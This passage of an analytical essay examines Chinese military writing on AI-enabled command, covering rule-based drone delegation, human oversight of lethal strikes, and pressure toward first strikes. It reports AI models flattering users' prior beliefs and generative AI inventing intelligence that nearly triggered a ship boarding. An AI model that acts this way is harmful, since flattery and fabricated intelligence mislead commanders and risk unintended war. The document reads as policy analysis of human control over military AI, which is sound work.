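Conley's tool is a good American example of learning during a war. His specialists saw on the first day that aircraft were at risk and quickly found a way to warn the crews. But people noticed the problem and adapted the software, whereas Yuan and colleagues expect much of this learning to happen inside the weapons.

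## The late-2026 debate on what human commanders are for

Yuan Yi and colleagues expected weapons to do much of their wartime learning without people. In the month after their article appeared, *PLA Daily* published three more that are relevant to what commanders would still do. All three accept that software calculates faster than any officer. They differ over whether officers must still make judgements during the fight or can make most of them beforehand.

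### Three articles in four weeks

On 5 November, PLA Daily carried an article on the uncertainty of intelligentized command. It accepts that better sensors and faster computers have made the battlefield more "transparent", but argues that uncertainty has moved into every link of the chain of command, where it is harder to see.

Suppose software must recognise a vehicle, match it with a radio signal, predict where it will be and choose a weapon, and gets each step right 90 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all four right only 66 percent of the time. An officer passing on a doubtful report may sound doubtful, but a screen that shows the commander one recommended strike, with the last step's "90 percent" beside it, hides most of the risk of error.

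*Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025), a study of PLA command for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, describes an earlier PLA worry of this kind. In 2022 Nie Xiaoli and Wang Zhe warned in *PLA Daily* of a "cocoon room effect", in which a learning algorithm shows its user more and more of the same sort of information. A commander who keeps opening reports about the northern flank would see less and less about the southern one. An American article, War on the Rocks' *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (2020), had gone further, predicting that AI would thicken the fog of war, partly because it makes deception easier.

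A week after the article on uncertainty, Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng published the article that also warned of cascading failures. They think the traditional hierarchy of headquarters is too slow because reports go up and orders come down one level at a time. They want commanders to do more of their work earlier, by designing rules under which large numbers of "micro decision centres" would sense, judge, decide and act. They expect this to make a force faster and harder to destroy.

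In their account, people move from being in the loop to being on the loop, and may eventually leave it. They still design the rules and act as "final arbiters", and they concentrate on strategic judgement, risk and ethical choices.

On 3 December, PLA Daily published an article on how commanders' competence can meet the challenge of algorithms. According to the article, algorithms calculate fast, recognise patterns and process huge amounts of information, but nothing can replace people in decisions about war, because people understand complex situations, grasp the nature of war, make value judgements and bear ultimate responsibility. Li Shihua and colleagues were more critical of commanders in PLA Daily in May 2021, when they called decisions based only on a commander's experience "dull and slow".

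The November and December positions are closer than they look, since Sheng and colleagues also leave ethics and the final decision to people. They differ mainly in when people do their thinking. An officer has to understand a complex situation as it happens, whereas a designer of rules does most of the thinking before the fight.

### From in the loop to out of it

Iida found in 2020 that PLA authors already expected people to withdraw from the fighting to the rear, where they would decide strategy and command campaigns. In May of that year, a PLA Daily article listed the possible disappearance of human supervision among the dangers of military AI. Sheng and colleagues treat this disappearance as a possible last stage of development, though they add that a more autonomous system needs more human rules and supervision.

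Those two positions are hard to combine. Someone who takes no part once the system is running can't stop a particular strike. A "final arbiter" out of the loop could only decide whether to switch the system on and what it may do, and later judge whether it acted properly.

Kania found the PLA fairly pragmatic about such questions compared with American and NATO forces. Its writers asked which arrangement would work best and did not treat traditional human control as an absolute requirement. But they did value people. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi predicted in 2016 that a combination of human and machine intelligence would be the highest form of intelligence.

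### A drone group under rules

Sheng and colleagues want headquarters to write in advance the rules of engagement, the limits on authority, and the logic by which units coordinate. They give no example. In a hypothetical one, a brigade sends 12 drones to hunt mobile air-defence radars between 02:00 and 04:00, in an area of 20 by 10 kilometres.

| | What the group may do alone | What goes back to an officer |
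|---|---|---|
| Movement | Choose routes, keep formation, avoid threats, replace a lost drone | Leaving the area or staying after 04:00 |
| Jamming | Jam any radar that is tracking a drone | Jamming frequencies that civilian aircraft use |
| Attack | Strike an air-defence radar if confidence is at least 95 percent and no building stands within 200 metres | Any other target, lower confidence, or a building nearby |
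| Ammunition | Fire up to four missiles | Firing a fifth |

The entries on movement are close to what PLA authors have already proposed. A PLA Daily article of April 2023 called for unmanned craft to keep formation and avoid threats on their own between start and end points set by their task. It also acknowledged that unmanned systems then had little autonomy.

At 02:40 a drone detects a radar in an open field with 97 percent confidence. Its group finds the nearest armed drone, which fires. No officer approved this strike, though one approved the rule that allowed it. At 03:10 another drone sees a truck that may be carrying a radar with its transmitter off. Confidence is only 70 percent, so the group sends the picture to an officer and keeps watching until the officer answers.

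Some delegation is hard to avoid once one person controls many drones. An operator with 12 drones has an average of five minutes an hour for each. The Russian magazine Expert notes that the more drones an operator handles, the more often the decision passes to the onboard software.

Rules are also more flexible than a plan. A plan might send the fifth drone to a particular hill at 02:40, while rules let the group send whichever drone is closest when a radar appears. Sheng and colleagues write that forces built around preconfigured plans have trouble coping with swarms, which helps explain why they prefer rules.

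### When the software has to ask

Like Li Shihua and colleagues, Sheng and colleagues regard AI as a "black box". They write that in war, this means people may miss a misjudgement until it is too late, fail to find its cause, and struggle to establish who was responsible. They therefore want systems to be tested for stability before they enter service, and designed so that people can trace how they produced an option. They also want human review points in the chain of decisions, and an automatic return to human judgement when a system's confidence is low.

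The return to human judgement works well for the truck at 03:10, because the officer has time and the group can wait, but it works less well when many cases arrive together. Suppose ten such groups each find 60 possible targets an hour, and 20 percent of these fall below the confidence limit. Officers then receive 120 cases an hour, or one every 30 seconds. If jamming and decoys raise the share below the limit to 60 percent, officers receive a case every 10 seconds, so the safeguard gives them the most work when the enemy is fighting hardest.

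Jamming can also cut the link to the officer, so the rules have to specify what the group does when it can't consult the officer. If it holds its fire, the enemy can protect any doubtful target by jamming the link. If it attacks anyway, it does so without the officer's judgment when that judgment might have been most useful.

A more basic difficulty is that software can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. A good decoy might score 98 percent as a real target, so the case would never reach a person. This is an example of the hidden uncertainty discussed in the 5 November article. A fixed review point, such as an officer's approval for every strike, would catch some of the cases that a confidence limit misses, but it would slow down all the others.

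### Ten seconds to approve a strike

Suppose the brigade does require an officer to approve every strike, and a radar will move out of reach in ten seconds. The screen shows a picture, a recommendation and the figure of 96 percent. The officer doesn't have time to study the picture properly or ask for another sensor. With only the machine's data, most officers would probably follow its recommendation, as Johnson feared.

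But ten seconds is enough for the officer to use something they already know. An officer who knows that a friendly patrol entered the area five minutes ago can refuse the strike at once, even if nobody has updated the software. Approval in seconds is therefore a poor check on the software's target identification, but it still lets the officer use facts the software doesn't have.

Whether strikes need approval also determines what happens when an officer runs out of time. Suppose three strike recommendations arrive within the same ten seconds and the officer can consider only one. If every strike needs approval, at most one goes ahead, but if strikes go ahead unless the officer stops them, at least two happen that no one has considered.

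In an interview reported by 聯合新聞網, a Taiwanese journalist suggested to Chou Yu-ping, a former planning chief of Taiwan's air defence command, that fully autonomous attack drones have changed the human decision from "engage" to a last-moment "wave-off". Chou said that AI can only give a probability that something is a target, and that showing this number to a commander with almost no time to decide puts the whole moral burden on whoever presses the button. He wants operators to question the software's answer before they accept it. He was talking about Taiwan's air defences, but a Chinese officer would face the same problem.

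The 3 December article's point about ultimate responsibility gives another reason to require human approval, since requiring it identifies someone who must answer for a strike. That may make officers more careful, but it doesn't give them more time, so an officer who had ten seconds may be blamed for a choice the software had effectively already made.

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, the American researchers Annett and Giordano (2026) call the usual answer, that no machine may use lethal force without human approval, "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that a request to approve or veto a specific strike comes far too late in the process.

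### Judgement before the fight

Sheng and colleagues' best answer to this problem is to have commanders exercise their judgement when they write the rules. A commander may have days to set the drone group's limits, and can consult lawyers, ask other officers to find faults and run the rules through thousands of simulated fights.

Suppose the simulations show that with a 90 percent confidence limit, the drones destroy nine of ten radars but also hit three civilian trucks. With a 95 percent limit, they destroy seven radars and hit one truck. Choosing between them is the kind of value judgement the 3 December article reserves for people. A commander can make that choice far better at a desk than an officer can in ten seconds, and the choice then applies to every strike that night.

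The rules can fail in a situation nobody foresaw. Suppose the fighting has disabled a nearby airport's radar, and at 03:30 the enemy turns on an air-defence radar in an open field to guide in an airliner full of evacuees. The air-defence radar is inside the area, no building is near it, and the software identifies it with 98 percent confidence, so under the rules the group attacks.

The software has identified the object correctly, so the confidence limit doesn't prevent the attack. Confidence measures how well an object fits a category such as "air-defence radar", not whether attacking things in that category still makes sense. An officer on the loop who had heard about the flight could stop the attack if the link worked and the officer was watching at that moment, but nobody could stop it with people out of the loop.

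The commander could add a rule about airliners the next day, but nobody can list every such case in advance. A general rule to send back anything unusual would help only if the software could recognise unusual cases. If the software were too cautious, it would send nearly everything back to officers, who would again have ten seconds for each case.

The enemy can also learn the rules by watching the drones. After a few nights it may notice that they never attack near buildings, and park its radars beside houses. Rules that stay the same for weeks are one example of the fixed forms that a PLA Daily article of June 2026 urges commanders not to cling to. The article draws on Sun Tzu's comparison of an army with water, which has no constant shape.

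Sheng and colleagues would probably accept this, because they argue that no preset advantage lasts and that a force must keep learning throughout a war. But they don't explain who may change the rules during a battle. If a senior commander must approve every change, the enemy can exploit the gap in the meantime. If the software changes the rules itself, people are no longer designing them. One compromise would be to let the software tighten the rules on its own, for example by raising the confidence limit, but allow only a commander to loosen them.

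### What officers would need to be good at

Sheng and colleagues expect people to need greater understanding, stronger ethics and more ability to handle emergencies as systems become more intelligent. War on the Rocks describes something similar among fighter pilots. As aircraft became easier to fly, air forces also made pilots responsible for radar, then guided missiles, then electronic attack.

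The PLA has long worried about its commanders' abilities. According to Kania, Chinese military leaders, including Xi, began complaining in 2015 of the "five incapables". They said some commanders could not judge a situation, understand what their superiors intended, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. The PLA responded by holding more realistic exercises against specialised opposing forces and trying to train junior commanders to decide for themselves. PLA reports still suggest that the PLA has not fully solved the problem, though Kania thinks it has made real progress.

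This history gives the PLA a reason to want help from software, but it also complicates delegation by rules. The drone group takes over routine deployments and decisions, leaving officers mainly with unexpected situations, which some reportedly handled badly. Officers would also get less practice. An officer who used to identify 100 targets a week might see only five, all ambiguous.

RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study for Britain's foreign ministry, warns that relying too much on automated tools may weaken professional judgement. It recommends that staff keep the skills to challenge a machine's output and to work when the system fails. For the drone group, this might mean exercises in which officers identify targets without the software, even though the software is faster.

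### Central control and junior officers' initiative

Kania writes that the PLA wants unified, centralised command at the strategic level and for coordinating joint operations. It also wants commanders to show "subjective initiative", meaning that they act on their own judgement when a battle is complex and uncertain. The theatre commands, which direct forces in each region, appear to be training for a mixture of the two. In her view, the scale of recent reforms casts doubt on the claim that the PLA is too inflexible to adapt.

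Technology could upset this balance. In *PLA Daily* in June 2026, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao discussed "precise command", in which better information lets a headquarters direct its forces in finer detail. They want commanders to use technology to closely control key forces, but warn against interfering too much, getting lost in local details and suppressing subordinates' initiative. They argue that how closely a commander controls a unit should depend on the mission, the battlefield and the subordinates' ability, but a commander who doubts his subordinates could use that last criterion to justify directing everything himself.

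The US Army faces much the same choice. Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* asks how an army can preserve decentralised command while bringing AI into every task. Generals might be tempted to use the network to run small fights themselves, as Johnson expected, but a captain can also use it to see what neighbouring units are doing and act without asking permission.

Sheng and colleagues present delegation by rules as a move away from central control, but in one respect it may increase that control. A company commander who knows the purpose of an attack can depart from the plan to achieve it, while a drone group stays within conditions that headquarters wrote. If drones replace units that junior officers used to lead, forces can act quickly in more places on the battlefield, but fewer people there exercise judgement.

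Delegation by rules might appeal to the Party, which puts great weight on controlling its army, because it could speed up operations without giving officers more freedom. In most PLA units a commander shares authority with a political commissar, and the unit's Party committee makes the major decisions. A committee can't meet in ten seconds, but it can approve a set of rules the day before. The appeal to the Party is only an inference from how the PLA is organised. Kania does not argue that the PLA wants AI for this purpose, and Sheng and colleagues don't mention Party control.

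There is firmer evidence that the leadership is concerned about its officers' loyalty. In early December 2026 the Central Military Commission issued new measures on choosing and promoting officers. According to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, a *PLA Daily* commentary published on 4 December, a day after the article on irreplaceable human judgement, said the measures would help keep the gun in the hands of people loyal to the Party. The commentary also called for digital and intelligent tools in personnel work to help the PLA judge people better.

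The commentary does not discuss command software, but software that asks officers to approve strikes could also record each refusal. Officers could blame the software if they approved a bad recommendation, but would have nobody else to blame if they rejected a good one. If promotion depended partly on that record, approving would usually be the safer choice for an officer, even one with plenty of time to think.

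## PLA authors on war control and the pressure to strike first

The most dangerous recommendation an officer could approve too readily is a preemptive attack on a country that seems about to strike. Some PLA authors treat escalation as manageable if a state's forecasts are good enough, while others fear that faster machines would push both sides into firing. *PLA Daily* printed traces of both views on a single page on 7 May 2020.

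### War control

In the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*, war control (*zhanzheng kongzhi*) means precisely adjusting the intensity and scope of the fighting to serve the policy behind the war, as Wang and Dotson explain. The textbook sets four limits. A war must not:

- grow until it threatens the nation's survival;
- cause a domestic and a foreign crisis at the same time;
- do fundamental harm to China's economic interests;
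- compromise the country's development goals.

Wang and Dotson find that, within those limits, PLA theorists accept considerable risk and treat escalation as a useful tool. In a hypothetical blockade, the PLA might stop merchant ships, then fire on one, then destroy a coastal radar, and halt when the other government gave way. The plan works only if the PLA can predict how that government will respond to each step.

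PLA authors writing in 2014 and 2015 wanted "two-way" control. Commanders would direct their own forces and also limit the enemy's choices by attacking its weapons and information systems. They argued that if both sides tried this, the one with the better technology would win.

The PLA takes war control seriously. An earlier CNA study of conventional conflict drew on more than two dozen PLA texts, most of them published since 2008, and found that higher authorities had made the control of crises an essential mission. In a review published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017), Burgess Laird also found it to be a major subject in authoritative Chinese writing. But Wang and Dotson point out that war control was still an aspiration in 2019 and that the PLA had not clearly codified it as warfighting doctrine.

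Kaufman (2023), in *Planning for Escalation*, found that civilian and military writers across two decades shared a confidence that planners can forecast and calculate the course of a crisis, and can eliminate human error by systematically evaluating every option. She describes PLA planners as more averse to uncertainty than to risk. Such a planner might prefer a dangerous plan whose risks can be calculated to a less dangerous one with an unpredictable outcome.

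Kaufman also found that these authors rarely consider how an opponent might interpret an action the PLA means as calming. In the blockade example, the PLA might destroy one radar as a limited signal, but the government that lost it would have a gap in its air defences and might expect bombers to come through.

### The link to the algorithm game

War control requires knowledge of the enemy's intentions and reactions that no human commander seems able to get. Li Minghai had promised rapid and accurate forecasts of the battle. In April 2019 Wang and Dotson combined these ideas, arguing that AI might let PLA planners raise or lower the intensity of a war with predictable results.

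They infer this connection. The passages they quote from Li are about winning a war, not limiting one, and they write only that strategists like him "appear to propose" such control. They also doubt that an AI system could cope with the chaos of a real battle or that commanders would accept its decisions. The inference is reasonable because both ideas depend on predicting what the enemy will do next. A planner could therefore combine them, but the inference is not evidence that anyone in the PLA has done so.

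Such a planner could become overconfident even if the software worked as designed. Suppose a staff simulates a limited strike 1,000 times. In each of 900 runs, the enemy backs down and the PLA loses one ship. In each of the other 100, a large war follows and the PLA loses 200. The average loss is about 21 ships, but no single run produced that result.

Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang made a similar point on the *PLA Daily* page of 7 May 2020. They wrote that the results of complex military problems vary widely, so even the average of many simulations may be far from what happens. Better models can't remove this gap, because it comes from randomness in war itself. They recommended using simulations to understand a problem rather than to predict its outcome. On the same page, Li Jiyong expected infantry with intelligent decision aids to control the course of a battle precisely.

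### The warning of May 2020

The same page carried an article by Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei whose title means "Keep the Risks of Intelligentization under Control". They imagine a fully automated battlefield where, as soon as war breaks out, AI locates targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers and works out how to strike them quickly. They then reason as follows:

1. AI shortens the process of making decisions in war.
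2. The opponent has less time to respond and decide.
3. Each side wants to avoid being caught on the defensive.
4. The inclination to strike first rises sharply, which puts strategic stability at great risk.

They add that if states also automate strategic decisions, a misjudgement could be devastating. They mention silos, which mostly hold nuclear missiles, so a government that saw conventional weapons heading for its silos could not be sure the attacker wanted only a conventional war.

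Xu and Yang explain why states would build such systems anyway. The technology is not yet robust or predictable, but it promises a strategic advantage, and no great power dares to fall behind. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each make the sensible choice for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose each state gets 3 points if both wait until military AI is reliable, and 1 point if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and get 1 point instead of 3.

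PLA authors also worry about how unreliable AI systems will interact. When several sides deploy AI in the same area, each system complicates the environment for the others, and their conflicting interpretations of it make an accident more likely. Unmanned submarines, unmanned aircraft and software blur the line between reconnaissance and attack, so one side may mistake the other's reconnaissance for the start of a war.

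Cheap machines and low casualties could make governments more willing to fight. Qiu Hao and Liang Kui had made the same argument in October 2019, writing that such wars would look "humane" and cheap. They added that weapons hidden in cyberspace, space or the deep sea make it hard to tell who started a fight.

Xu and Yang call for attention to these dangers but propose no remedy.

### A warning that may be false

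Suppose countries A and B are in a crisis, and A's software estimates a 50 percent chance that B is about to attack its airfields and missile bases. If A strikes first, war is certain and A loses 40 units, whatever B was planning. If A waits, it loses nothing unless B attacks, in which case its loss depends on how much it could save beforehand.

With several hours' notice, A can move most of its aircraft and launchers, so it loses 60 if B attacks. Its expected loss from waiting is 30, less than the 40 it would lose by striking first. With ten minutes' notice, nearly everything is still at its base, so A loses 100 if B attacks. Its expected loss from waiting is 50, so A does better by striking first. B is no more hostile in the second case, and the warning is no more reliable.

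A would also have used those hours to check the warning. Suppose another sensor detects real preparations nine times out of ten and gives a false alarm one time in ten. If it finds nothing, the chance of an attack falls from 50 percent to 10 percent. If a second, equally reliable and independent check also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1 percent. If A has only ten minutes, it may have to act before making either check, when the chance of an attack still appears to be 50 percent.

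The slowest checks disappear first:

- waiting for a satellite or aircraft to pass over B's bases;
- finding out whether B's forces are only on exercise;
- asking diplomats what B's government seems to want;
- calling B's leaders;
- a discussion among A's own leaders about whether they can afford to wait.

Software can still compare data already in the network faster than people can. But if every sensor feeds the same model, the checks may share one mistake, and they can't determine what the other side intends. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) argues that stability may depend on ensuring that warning does not "outrun understanding". It opens with the Chinese exercise Joint Sword-2024A, which Taiwan's neighbours watched for signs of escalation. Many of the ships and aircraft in the exercise might also take part in the first hours of a real blockade.

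According to the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, citing CNN, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship in 2026 because of intelligence that generative AI had invented. An aircraft with armed soldiers had already taken off, and the boarding was minutes away, when an official who was still checking the intelligence found that it was false. One person involved said the boarding could have started a war with China. The official had time to find the error because the aircraft had to fly to the ship, and the soldiers could still turn back, whereas most missiles can't be recalled after launch.

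So far only A has received a warning, but B can see A's precautions. If A moves its launchers out of their bases, B's software may classify this as preparation for an attack and put B's forces on alert, which A's software then counts as confirmation. Suppose each side starts with a 20 percent estimate that the other will attack, each round of alerts adds 10 percentage points, and either side would strike if its estimate rose above 40 percent. Both estimates pass 40 percent in the third round. The governments have three hours to talk to each other if a round takes an hour, but only three minutes if the alerts are automatic and a round takes a minute. This is one way the interacting systems that Xu and Yang describe could start a war that nobody planned.

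### What takes the pressure off

The pressure on A to strike first depends on how much A would lose by being attacked first and how much it would lose by attacking first. In this example, A should strike only if the probability of being attacked is greater than the loss from attacking first divided by the loss from being attacked first.

| Situation | Cost to A of being attacked first | Cost to A of striking first | A strikes if the chance of attack exceeds |
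|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of warning | 60 | 40 | 67 percent |
| Ten minutes of warning | 100 | 40 | 40 percent |
| Ten minutes, but A's forces can survive an attack | 60 | 40 | 67 percent |
| Ten minutes, and both sides' forces can survive | 60 | 55 | 92 percent |

Forces that can survive an attack, such as submarines at sea and launchers that keep moving, let A wait even when it has only minutes, because it can still respond afterward. If B has them too, A gains little by striking first.

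Survivable forces may also affect which systems states build. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to use AI in ways that raise the risk of machine-speed escalation the more confident they are that they could retaliate after an attack. He presents this as an early judgement because there is still little experience with military AI.

Under a policy of waiting, by contrast, A would decide in advance to respond only to an attack, never to a warning, so B would have less reason to fear A's false alarms. In the crisis example, A's best choice is to wait if it believes that B will wait too, so reassurance can prevent a first strike. It can't stop the arms race that Xu and Yang describe, because a state in that race gains by rushing even if it trusts its rival to hold back.

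China's official policy of not using nuclear weapons first only partly commits it to waiting for an enemy to strike. The policy doesn't cover conventional missiles, which China could use to attack an enemy's combat system. It also doesn't necessarily rule out launching nuclear missiles on warning of an incoming nuclear attack.

A direct line between governments can restore one of the lost checks if someone answers in time. In September 2026 the United States proposed a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to China, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, and days later Washington announced one. The two countries had agreed in late 2024 that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement doesn't give those people more time to decide.

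Two-way war control would tend to undo these arrangements. If the PLA attacked an opponent's radars and communications to limit its choices, the opponent could no longer check what was happening. Its leaders might conclude that the main attack had begun and fire their remaining missiles. The attempt to control the war would then have increased the pressure that Xu and Yang feared.

### The warnings of 2026

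Similar fears, including of unintended first strikes, appeared in the 2023 *PLA Daily* articles that Takagi reviewed. On 12 November 2026 Sheng Fei and colleagues warned that highly autonomous offensive weapons may make conflict more likely, increase the risk of misjudgement and damage strategic stability. They wrote that missing and outdated international rules worsen the danger.

Writing later, Sheng and colleagues share Xu and Yang's concern but blame autonomous weapons rather than shorter decision times. They also leave out the step in which an opponent with too little time decides to strike first, so a reader could conclude that keeping a person in charge of the weapons solves the problem.

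According to Sputnik's Arabic service, citing the South China Morning Post, the Chinese military was worried in June 2026 about "sycophancy", the tendency of some AI models to fit their answers to what the user already believes. The military expected this to increase the risk of tactical and strategic misjudgement. In the example above, a commander who already suspected B might get an estimate of 50 percent where a neutral model would have given 30. With ten minutes' warning, that difference would be enough to make A strike.

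This could be a particular problem in a crisis with the United States, because Kaufman finds a persistent confirmation bias in Chinese views of American intentions. The paper sensibly recommends that, for sensitive tasks, a model should show its assumptions, the evidence against its answer, other possible scenarios and the level of risk. Different models should check each other, and people should review the result. Models can do their checks in seconds, but a person needs time to weigh the evidence against an attack, and a faster decision cycle is meant to save that time.

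Official statements, including the defence ministry's warning in March about American use of AI, have been more general. In September, officials and experts at the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, warned that military AI could leave people less time to decide, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. Both warnings were partly for a foreign audience, so the articles in *PLA Daily* are better evidence of what officers tell each other.

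### Whether advocates of speed reply

The newspaper section Military Forum published Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng's case for faster decisions in February 2020, Xu and Yang's warning about speed three months later, and Li Shihua and colleagues' figures on the shrinking decision cycle in May 2021. Xu Sanfei is listed as the responsible editor on all three pages. The heading above the 2021 figures describes windows of advantage as fleeting. That idea is useful to a battery commander in a war, but it gives a government in a crisis a reason to strike first.

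Arguments for speed have not become more cautious either. A January 2026 article in People's Daily called for redesigning command processes to make them faster and more adaptable, according to Chinascope.

Sheng and colleagues make both arguments in one article. They first present military competition as a driving force, with each state trying to move early and avoid a capability gap, and they recommend countering intelligent technology with more advanced intelligent technology. Near the end, they list an arms race among the dangers. Sheng and colleagues do not connect these two passages, which together describe the prisoner's dilemma of 2020.

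Their remedies for this danger are final human control, red lines for military AI and an international framework with broad participation. Such a framework could slow the race if states kept to it. But none of these remedies limits how fast a force may decide or strike, so the other side would have no more time in a crisis, and a leader with final control but only two minutes to use it may still feel forced to fire.

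Advocates of speed could give a better reply. Suppose an enemy missile takes 12 minutes to arrive and A's staff needs 8 minutes to work out what is happening, leaving A's leaders 4 minutes to decide. If software does the staff's work in 1 minute, the leaders have 11. Understanding a warning faster thus gives leaders more time to decide, while attacking faster gives the other side's leaders less. None of these PLA authors makes this distinction.

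A could also easily lose this gain. If B used its own technology to cut the missile's arrival time to 5 minutes, A's leaders would be back to 4 minutes.

Contributors to a newspaper forum can leave such a conflict unresolved because each is responsible for only one article. Officers writing a war plan would have to resolve it, for example when deciding whether the first strike should hit the radars that would let the other side recognise a false alarm.

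## Chinese scholars on whether AI upsets strategic stability

Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei feared in 2020 that a faster decision cycle would push states into striking first. Later that year Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, the civilian scholars who rejected the idea of an intelligentized stage of war, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They also expected AI to speed up the cycle but argued that this would strengthen conventional deterrence between great powers, leave nuclear deterrence intact and make war less likely. Jia was a lecturer at China Foreign Affairs University in Beijing and Wang an associate professor at Peking University.

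### From better weapons to fewer wars

Jia and Wang examine a military system in three parts: its units, its structure and the process of fighting.

Some Chinese scholars expect AI to make lost units easier to replace. The F-22 fighter took 15 years from its prototype's first flight to initial service, and a fighter pilot takes about five years and $3 million to $11 million to train. An air force can't replace either during a short war. But once engineers have trained a program to fly, they can copy it into every new drone.

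A military system's structure depends on key nodes, which are its command centres, main sensors and networks, and large weapons platforms. An aircraft carrier is all three. Jia and Wang expect drone swarms to operate without such nodes, but they don't expect a whole force to do so. A great power still needs carriers and airfields because of distance, and a long-range radar needs a big antenna and a lot of power.

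In combat, the pilot is now the slowest part of a modern fighter's decision cycle, because radar and data links supply information faster than a person can act on it. Software could remove that delay.

Together, these changes make attacks on key nodes more effective without making the nodes much safer. Each great power could therefore wreck the other's system more efficiently. Jia and Wang think this deters both, since a war would soon leave each with a force that no longer worked. They compare the situation to early nuclear deterrence, which they consider less stable than later nuclear deterrence but good enough to keep the peace.

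Their argument about nuclear weapons is separate. They take their definition of strategic stability from Li Bin, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It rests on each side's ability to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate with unacceptable damage. To upset this, AI would have to help one side find, destroy or intercept the other's nuclear weapons, and Jia and Wang see physical obstacles to each:

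- Software can only process signals that a sensor has picked up. If a weapon is too faint for the radar, better software doesn't help.
- Drones with conventional warheads can't break a hardened silo. They would also struggle to reach every mobile launcher hidden in mountain tunnels, or every missile submarine in the open ocean.
- Drones lack the range to attack missiles just after launch from deep inside a large country, and later in flight the missiles are too fast for them.

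A country that is sure it can retaliate doesn't need to launch its missiles on warning of an attack. Jia and Wang conclude that AI would not dangerously shorten the time for nuclear decisions, because leaders could wait.

### The assumptions behind the conclusion

The conventional half of the argument works only if the side that is hit first can still hit back. Suppose each side has ten key nodes and needs five to fight as a system. With older weapons, a surprise attack destroys four. The victim still has six, so it can do the same to the attacker, and neither gains by going first. With better weapons, a surprise attack destroys eight, leaving the victim with two and able to do little in return. Each side can now do more damage to the other, but each also has a strong reason to strike first.

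Jia and Wang come close to this problem when they write that conventional forces would find it hard to keep fighting after their system had failed. Their solution is a swarm that survives the first attack and strikes back on its own, possibly at civilian infrastructure. They consider this a distant possibility, and one that carries serious ethical and escalation risks. Without such a swarm, the victim would have to fire while the enemy's missiles were still in the air, the kind of rushed decision that Xu and Yang feared.

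Part of the argument may still hold because both countries are so large. The United States has bases on several continents, and China has a large interior, so a surprise attack could hardly disable either country's whole force. But it could disable the forces in one region, and Jia and Wang expect a war between the two countries in the western Pacific.

The nuclear half is less dated because it depends more on geography and physics than on what AI could do in 2020. It covers launchers and warheads but leaves out the headquarters and communication links needed to order a launch, and a surviving submarine is little use for deterrence if nobody can send it an order.

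It also assumes that governments feel as secure as the physics suggests they should. Jia and Wang cite an estimate of 290 Chinese warheads in 2019 and take the small number as a sign that China trusted its weapons to survive. The US Defense Department's 2024 report on the Chinese military put the total above 600 and described Chinese work towards launching on warning. China may have other reasons for the build-up, such as American missile defences, but its behaviour suggests that it feels some need to hurry.

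### Zhao and Li's underwater drone

Jia and Wang end their nuclear argument by conceding two risks. A country whose conventional forces are falling behind might gamble on its nuclear superiority, and a conventional war might escalate by accident because conventional and nuclear forces are mixed together.

For the second, they quote a 2019 paper by Tong Zhao and the same Li Bin whose definition they use. Zhao and Li wrote it for the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center in Beijing, though Zhao has since moved to the Carnegie Endowment in Washington. Their example is an underwater drone, which can threaten attack submarines and nuclear missile submarines alike. The escalation might run as follows:

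1. In a crisis, the United States sends drones after China's attack submarines.
2. China can't tell whether the drones are also hunting its missile submarines, so it fears for its nuclear deterrent.
3. China responds with strong military countermeasures.
4. The United States sees these as a provocation and responds in turn.

Neither government intends a nuclear confrontation, but the fear that the drones could find every missile submarine is enough to start the sequence, even if they can't. China might act as if its deterrent were in danger even if Jia and Wang are right that it would survive.

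AI would worsen the problem by making such drones cheap enough to deploy in large numbers. If China's software also classified each contact within seconds, commanders might see 20 threats to the missile submarines before anyone had worked out what the first drone was doing.

### The case for weaker deterrence

Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao of Shanghai International Studies University think AI weakens nuclear deterrence itself. Their article, *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* (2024), appeared in a Shanghai policy journal and is mainly about American military strategy. It gives three reasons:

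- A surprise first attack by autonomous weapons may be impossible to trace, and a state can't deter an attacker it can't identify.
- New technology makes existing attacks deadlier and creates new ones that are also hard to trace, which encourages more hostile acts.
- The leader in the technology may win everything, so every competitor races to build more and stronger systems, and the situation may slip out of control.

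Liu and Li take the first two reasons from other Chinese authors and do not test them. The first reason is weak for the attack that matters most, a strike meant to destroy a great power's nuclear forces. Such a strike would need hundreds of weapons, which very few states have, so the victim would have a good idea who was responsible.

Heavy punishment also deters attacks when the victim might not identify the attacker. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 if the victim identified it and retaliated. It should hold back if the chance of being identified is above 10 percent. If retaliation would cause a loss of only 15, as it might after a minor act of sabotage, that threshold rises to 67 percent. Untraceable weapons therefore weaken deterrence of small attacks much more than deterrence of nuclear war.

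The two pairs of scholars disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since Jia and Wang ask whether a state would start a nuclear war, while Liu and Li consider hostile acts of many kinds. AI could leave the fear of nuclear retaliation intact while making sabotage and drone attacks more common. But a small attack can lead to a large one, especially if it damages a radar or submarine that also serves the nuclear forces. A government that couldn't trace the attack might blame its rival in the crisis, even if someone else was responsible.

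Liu and Li's third reason is the race that Xu and Yang described as a prisoner's dilemma. Liu and Li acknowledge that heavier investment can make great powers less safe. Yet they advise China both to talk to the United States and to speed up its own AI development, and the faster development would keep the race going.

### Other Chinese specialists

When Jia and Wang wrote, many Chinese specialists already worried about AI's effect on strategic stability. In 2019, Luo Xi argued in the Beijing magazine *World Affairs* that AI might increase the risk of nuclear war. The reasons for concern that Jia and Wang cite and dispute include autonomous weapons that improve a first strike, surveillance that threatens the other side's ability to retaliate, and decision aids that shorten the course of a war.

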